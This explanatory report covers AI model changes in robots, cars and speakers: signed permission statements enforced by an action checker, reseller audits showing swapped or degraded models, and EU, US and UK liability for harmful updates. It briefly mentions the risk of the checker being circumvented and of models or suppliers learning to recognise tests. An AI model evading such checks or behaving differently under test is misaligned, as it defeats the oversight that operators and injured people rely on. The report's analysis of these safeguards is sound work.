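A home robot's statement might allow it to tidy rooms and load the dishwasher but forbid it to open the front door. A separate program would check the effect of every action the model proposes and block those that break the rules. If the robot got better at stacking plates, the statement and its hash would stay the same. Letting it open the door or switching to a new model supplier would require the operator's signature and produce a new hash on a public record.

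The attraction is that the limits would hold whichever model was in control. The researchers prove this under certain assumptions. Roughly, their result is:

chance of a forbidden action ≤ chance that the checker misjudges an action + chance that someone gets around the checker + chance that the cryptography fails

This sum doesn't depend on how good the learned model is. A terrible model could make the robot useless, but it couldn't give the robot new permissions. In software tests without physical robots, checkers that traced what an action did stopped violations that simpler filters missed.

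Qin and colleagues disclose that they built the systems they use as examples and tell readers to weigh them accordingly. They also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a checker that judges effects correctly, and that nobody knows how to build one for every possible action. It is fairly easy to tell whether a program is about to open a forbidden file, but much harder to tell whether a swing of a robot's arm will knock over a glass.

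An operator who gets too many signature requests will start approving them without reading. The statement itself can be so strict that the robot is useless or so loose that it prevents nothing. The researchers know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life under such a system.

Silent swaps remain a problem because the rule that a new supplier needs a signature works only if somebody notices the change. The researchers accept that behavioural tests can't guarantee that anyone will. They think evidence about suppliers that learn to recognise the tests has to come from cryptography or secure hardware.

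Even when everyone follows the rules, the statement covers what the robot may do, not how well it does it. A new model might carry plates closer to people's heads without breaking any rule. The hash would then stay the same, much as a car's RXSWIN can when its steering network changes. It would therefore make sense for a robot to report two hashes, one for its permissions and one for the model it has loaded.

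### The right model can still behave differently

Confirming a model's identity doesn't guarantee how well it will perform. In the audit of resellers, Zhang and colleagues tested three closely, and at all three the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the fingerprint of the real one. But on questions from medical licensing exams, the official service got 83.82% right, while the resellers' versions got only about 37%. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the genuine model but cut back the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money. If so, the weights were unchanged and a hash of them would have matched.

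Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 had fingerprints like a much smaller model's, yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on a hard mathematics test. A tester who checked only the scores might have missed the swap, and one who checked only the fingerprint would have missed the problem with Gemini.

The same is true of a car that passes all five checks. The checks can show that lanes-8 was loaded, that the carmaker approved it and that nobody had tampered with it, but not that it handles a wet road at night as well as lanes-7 did. The new network may get some cases wrong that the old one got right.

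But an investigator with proof of the model's identity knows which model to test. If the carmaker has kept the model file and the software that ran with it, the investigator can check the file's hash, run lanes-8 on recordings from the crash and compare its output with that of lanes-7.

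## Who is liable when changed behaviour injures someone?

In the EU, the company that made the device will usually be liable, even if it was careful and a remote change introduced the fault years after the sale. This applies only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. In the United States, the injured person will more often have to show that a company was careless.

### Judging a product as it was when sold

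An EU directive from 1985 makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, whether or not they were careless. But a manufacturer can avoid paying by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. American product liability law also focuses largely on a product's condition at the time of sale.

This rule makes sense for a kettle, because its maker can't stop the owner from dropping it or letting the cable fray, but much less sense for a car whose maker can change the brakes remotely. Volvo's cars left the factory with working brakes, and the company's update damaged them. A European driver injured after such an update could find that the old rule protected the carmaker, and would then have to prove negligence or rely on a contract. The driver could also argue that the update was a defective product, but it was unclear whether the 1985 directive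 covered software.

### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes this defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls. Anyone injured can claim, including bystanders. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, loss of private data, and damage to property that isn't used only for work. It doesn't cover damage to the defective device itself or purely financial losses, so an owner whose car only loses range or its parking assistant has to rely on other laws.

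The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it is in the device or in a data centre, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. If a talking toy bear tells a child where to find matches and the child gets burned, the company might argue that the bear only supplied information. The parents seem to have the better argument, because the company sold software that generates such answers, but courts have yet to decide a case like this under the directive.

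The directive also covers "related services", meaning digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble gives voice assistants as an example. If the device maker supplies such a service or consents to another company supplying it, the service counts as a component of the device. A company that builds a toy bear around a rented language model would therefore probably be liable for defects in that model. The directive is clearer on this point than the Cyber Resilience Act.

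A speaker's maker isn't liable for every service an owner might connect to the speaker, because making a connection possible does not by itself count as consent. Free software developed and shared outside any business is also exempt, but a robot maker that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects.

### Control after the sale

A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. Most connected cars, robots and speakers will therefore stay within that control for years. During this time, the manufacturer can't use the time-of-sale defence if the defect comes from:

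- software, including an update
- a related service
- the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe
- a substantial modification

The third item doesn't require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired may have to pay for the resulting injuries. It can defend itself if it offered the update and the owner didn't install it. A court can also reduce the compensation of an owner who negligently failed to install the update.

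If a robot injures a visitor after its owner failed to install an update, the owner's failure doesn't reduce the visitor's compensation, but the manufacturer could argue that the installation was outside its control. The visitor might then do better to show that the robot was already unsafe when it was sold, which may well be true if it needed a safety update.

The original manufacturer remains liable if it substantially modifies its product. Another company that does so without the manufacturer's consent, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive uses the definitions of "substantial modification" in product safety law where they exist. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes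 the hazard.

### Is a worse model a defective one?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and how any ability to learn affects the product.

A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, whether earlier or later. So a negative flip doesn't prove a defect on its own. If the old model kept a robot 60 centimetres away from people and the new one keeps it 40 centimetres away, 40 centimetres might still be safe enough. The comparison is still useful evidence, because it shows what the company could already achieve.

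A company can't excuse a dangerous product by listing its weaknesses. Even if a carmaker discloses in a release note that its car has become slower to detect pedestrians, it can still be liable when the car hits one.

Another important defence lets a company escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in its control. It doesn't matter what the company itself knew. This defence looks weak for many model swaps, because engineers already know how to run two versions through the same situations and compare them. It might work better for a fault that appears once in several hundred thousand runs, but a court could hold that enough testing would have found it, however expensive.

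Countries may depart from this defence. Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany, Sweden and several others are keeping it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

### Getting the evidence

The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Most people would find that nearly impossible if the company kept all the records to itself, so the directive helps them in two ways.

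Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents from information it already has, and the court can order it to present technical material in an understandable form. The request must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

Second, the court presumes that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

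1. The company does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A product that lacks a log required by law meets the second condition. The Machinery Regulation will require logs in many robots from January 2027, so a company that leaves them out may have to prove that its robot was not defective.

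A separate rule covers complicated cases. If proving a defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says the person doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

Companies can rebut all of these presumptions, but they have reason to worry that the rules will sometimes make them pay damages over a sound product. A neural network is always hard to explain, so courts could come to treat every case about one as excessively difficult to prove. But the injured person must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company has the model and can test it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than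 "excessive difficulties". It is unclear whether the directive allows that.

### Time limits and older devices

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue expires in any case ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years after for injuries that are slow to appear.

An ordinary update doesn't restart the ten-year period for claims, but a substantial modification does. Suppose a robot reaches the market in January 2027, gets a new model in November 2036 and injures someone in February 2037. If replacing the model was an ordinary update, the claim has expired, even though the new model was three months old. The injured person could argue that the model is a separate software product that reached the market in 2036. The preamble may allow this argument, because it refers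 only to the period for "the original product".

The old liability rules still apply to products that reached the market before December 9, 2026. They cover a speaker that its manufacturer delivered to a shop in November 2026, even if the shop sells it at Christmas and it gets a new AI model in 2028. The new directive might still apply if that model counts as a new product or a substantial modification, which courts will have to decide.

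A correction in May 2026 changed the starting date to close a gap. The original text covered products that reached the market after December 9, so products that reached it on December 9 itself fell under neither directive.

### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

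Germany has since passed its law, which applies from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026), about three weeks late.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

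In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to help people sue over AI when they have to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. Product liability law covers much of that gap when a device hurts someone, but it doesn't cover claims against an operator, such as a company that keeps using a warehouse robot it knows to be dangerous.

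### The United States

Liability in the US depends mainly on state law. Many courts follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that the 1998 Third Restatement moved liability for badly designed products closer to negligence. A court weighs a design's risks against its usefulness, and usually asks whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

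When a company replaces a model, the old model is an obvious candidate for that alternative, because the company had already built it. The company might reply that the new model is safer overall. If the update fixed more failures than it introduced, a jury could still find the new design reasonable, even though one of the new failures broke someone's arm. The injured person would have a better case if the company could have kept most of the improvement without losing the old behaviour, for instance by penalising new errors more heavily during training.

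Under the Third Restatement, courts judge a design as of the time of sale or distribution, and it isn't settled whether sending an update counts as a new distribution. An injured person may therefore sue for negligence in updating. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that others in the industry use, and that this failure caused the injury.

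Companies can also have a duty to warn people after a sale. Under the Third Restatement, this applies if a reasonable seller would give a warning because:

1. it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
2. it can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know of the risk
3. it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
4. the risk is serious enough to justify the cost

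A kettle maker often fails the second and third conditions because it doesn't know who bought its kettles. Amazon knows which account each Echo belongs to and can make it speak. Such a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't reach its customers, though it couldn't easily reach their visitors. Not every state recognises this duty, and the Restatement imposes a duty to recall only in limited circumstances.

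In federal court, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove a defect. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. It doesn't cover updates released before the accident, so an earlier fix for the same problem could show that the company knew about it.

In the best-known recent verdict on driver assistance, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 for a 2019 crash. A Model S on Autopilot had hit two people standing beside a parked car, killing one. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Two Californian juries had found in Tesla's favour in 2023.

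The Miami case was about how Tesla designed and promoted Autopilot, not about an update. But it shows how much can depend on a software record. Tesla had said it could not find key crash data, and an expert for the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer. No American verdict yet appears to have depended on a change to a driving model.

Congress hasn't settled who is liable either. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. It does not appear to have passed, and unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

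### Britain's insurers

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, someone hurt by an insured self-driving car can claim from its insurer without first proving what was wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has approved as self-driving, so a car with driver assistance remains under the ordinary rules for drivers.

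The policy can limit what the insurer pays when someone has not installed a safety-critical update, meaning one the vehicle would be unsafe to use without. The limit applies only to an insured person who knew, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical, and only if the missing update directly caused the accident. If the car hits a pedestrian, the insurer must still pay the pedestrian but may be able to recover the money from the insured person.

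A vague notice therefore weakens the insurer's position. An owner who reads about "general improvements" has little reason to think the car is unsafe without them. The limit also applies only to missing updates. If the owner promptly installs an update that makes the car worse, the insurer has to pay for an accident the update causes.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes responsibility for how an approved vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The regulator can act against the company, including by suspending its authorisation. The company answers mainly to the regulator, and the insurer must still pay victims. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

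An insurer trying to recover its payout after a bad update may face the defence that the product was not defective when it was sold, because Great Britain's product liability rules are still based on the 1985 directive. It might have to prove negligence instead. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026).

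### Should more control mean more liability?

Smith (2013) anticipated this problem in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, arguing that sellers' duties could expand as they gain more information about, access to and control over their products. He focused particularly on connected and automated cars, and included duties to anyone those products endanger.

Bryant Walker Smith's argument fits the four conditions for a post-sale warning well. A company can learn about the risk from the device's information, use its access to reach the owner, and use its control to make a cheap repair. A company that can fix a dangerous fault overnight has a much weaker excuse for leaving it alone than one that would have to recall a million products.

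This could punish companies for monitoring their products, since a company that collects no data can say it never knew. Smith suggests that the uncertainty could instead push companies even closer to their products. That seems plausible, because a company that expects to be blamed anyway will want evidence and a way to make repairs. People would lose privacy if the company started recording more of what happens in their homes to protect itself in court.

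A company might also give up control of its products to limit its liability. Under the EU directive, control ends when the manufacturer can no longer supply updates, so a manufacturer could avoid new duties by switching off its update system, though it would remain liable for defects that already existed. A minimum support period would reduce the incentive to end updates early.

In *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, Rebecca Crootof is more concerned about companies that interfere with devices on purpose. She describes how car companies can remotely disable a car within days of a missed payment, when they once would have had to negotiate first. If the owner then can't drive a sick child to hospital, the company's action contributes to the harm even though the car works as designed.

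In *Introducing Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2018) argues that existing law gives people too little recourse in such cases, and that courts should broaden their ideas of duty and causation. She also discusses fiduciary duties, which require someone to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client.

Her argument is most useful where a contract allows the interference, because ordinary negligence law can already handle a careless update that breaks someone's arm. A fiduciary duty would also be hard to apply to a model swap. Waymo's more assertive driving helped passengers get through traffic but startled pedestrians, and a duty to put passengers first could make that conflict worse. A duty of reasonable care towards everyone the car might hit seems more suitable.

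### A robot injures a visitor

Suppose a German care home buys a robot that reached the market in March 2027. The robot brings residents their meals. A model in a supplier's data centre plans the route, and a simple controller in the robot stops it when it touches something. In June 2028, the supplier replaces the model with another under the same name and tells nobody.

With the old model, the robot waited when someone in the corridor was bending down. With the new one, it steers around them, about 30 centimetres away. Three weeks after the change, a visitor bends to pick up a glove and steps back as the robot passes. It knocks her over, and she breaks her hip.

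She could sue several companies. This table compares her position in Germany with that of a visitor in an American state that follows the Third Restatement.

| Defendant | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable without fault if the robot was defective, including because of the rented model | Liable for a defective design at the time of sale, or for negligence afterwards |
| Model supplier | Liable without fault if its model was a defective component | Liable for negligence; product liability applies only if the court treats the model as a product |
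| Care home | Liable under ordinary German law, usually for negligence | Liable if it did not take reasonable care to protect visitors |
| Importer | Liable too if the robot maker is outside the EU | May be liable as a seller |

In Germany, she would probably claim first against the robot maker, whose name is on the robot. She would have to show that the public can expect a care-home robot to keep a safer distance from people who are bending down. Her case is stronger because the home's residents and many of its visitors are frail.

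The robot maker could argue that the robot was safe in March 2027. This should fail, because the model is a related service and the maker consented to the supplier providing it. The maker might then argue that it never consented to this particular replacement, which is a better argument if its contract with the supplier forbade unannounced changes. But the maker chose the service, sold it as part of the robot and could still send the robot updates itself, so a court would probably find that it had control.

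The supplier has a different defence. It isn't liable if the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. It could argue that it rents out a general-purpose model and that anyone who puts one in a heavy machine should add a sensor to keep the machine away from people. If the court decides that both the model and the robot were defective, the visitor can claim the full amount from either company.

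She would have a weaker claim against the care home unless it had been careless. If two residents had complained in the previous week that the robot was coming too close, and the staff had kept using it, the home could be liable as well.

In the United States, the injured woman could argue that the robot was already defective when it was sold, because its safety depended on a model that someone else could change. This argument doesn't depend on whether replacing the model counts as a new sale. A reasonable alternative design would have been a controller that keeps the robot at a safe distance from people whatever the model outputs. She could also sue the robot maker for negligence if it had no way to detect a changed model, and the supplier for replacing the model without notice. The supplier might reply that it owed no duty to a stranger, but that argument is much weaker if it knew its customer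 made robots for care homes.

### Which records decide the case

The visitor knows only that the robot hit her. Other people hold most of the useful evidence:

| Record | Who probably has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement log | Robot maker or care home | How fast and how close the robot passed |
| Dated log of model changes | Supplier | That the model changed three weeks earlier |
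| Requests and answers from that day | Supplier, perhaps the robot maker | Whether the model or the robot's own software chose the route |
| Copies of both models | Supplier | Whether the old model would have waited |
| Test results | Both companies | Whether they tested the robot around people bending down |
| Incident book | Care home | Whether anyone had complained before |

If the robot maker had required signed attestation records, they would settle which model produced the response. Without them, the case might depend on the supplier's own log.

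Suing only the robot maker may be a mistake in Germany. The directive lets the court order a defendant to disclose evidence at its disposal, but the robot maker may not have the supplier's logs or the old model. The directive leaves the rules for getting evidence from third parties to national law. If the visitor sues the supplier too, the court can order disclosure from both. American courts can generally order companies outside the case to hand over documents, so leaving out the supplier matters less there.

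A supplier might also delete old models or keep records of requests for only 30 days, while the visitor has three years to sue. She should have a lawyer write to both companies soon after the accident and ask them to preserve all records from before and after the swap.

### How contracts move the cost

A contract between the companies can't reduce the visitor's compensation under the EU directive, because she never agreed to the contract and the directive prohibits such limits. But the contract can determine which company ultimately pays.

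Suppose the court awards her €200,000, and the robot maker pays all of it. The robot maker then tries to recover the money from the supplier, whose model caused the accident. If their contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of €30,000, the robot maker still loses €170,000. German courts can reject some unfair standard terms, even between companies, so they might not enforce the limit.

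The EU directive explicitly allows a small software company, roughly one with fewer than 50 employees, to agree with a device maker that the maker won't seek repayment from it. This protects a start-up from a claim that could bankrupt it. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft left this rule out because ordinary contract law already covers such agreements. A large supplier may be able to negotiate similar protection because the robot maker needs its model.

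That would be bad for safety. Only the supplier knows about the change in advance, and a low liability limit gives it little financial reason to warn the robot maker, which would pay most of the compensation.

Reed Smith advises companies to state in their contracts who is responsible for safety-related updates and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. For a robot with a rented model, it would make sense to go further. The supplier could promise to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model, and to keep the old version and a dated log long enough to cover likely claims. Its liability limit could then apply only to announced changes, so if it swapped the model silently, it would have to repay the full €200,000.
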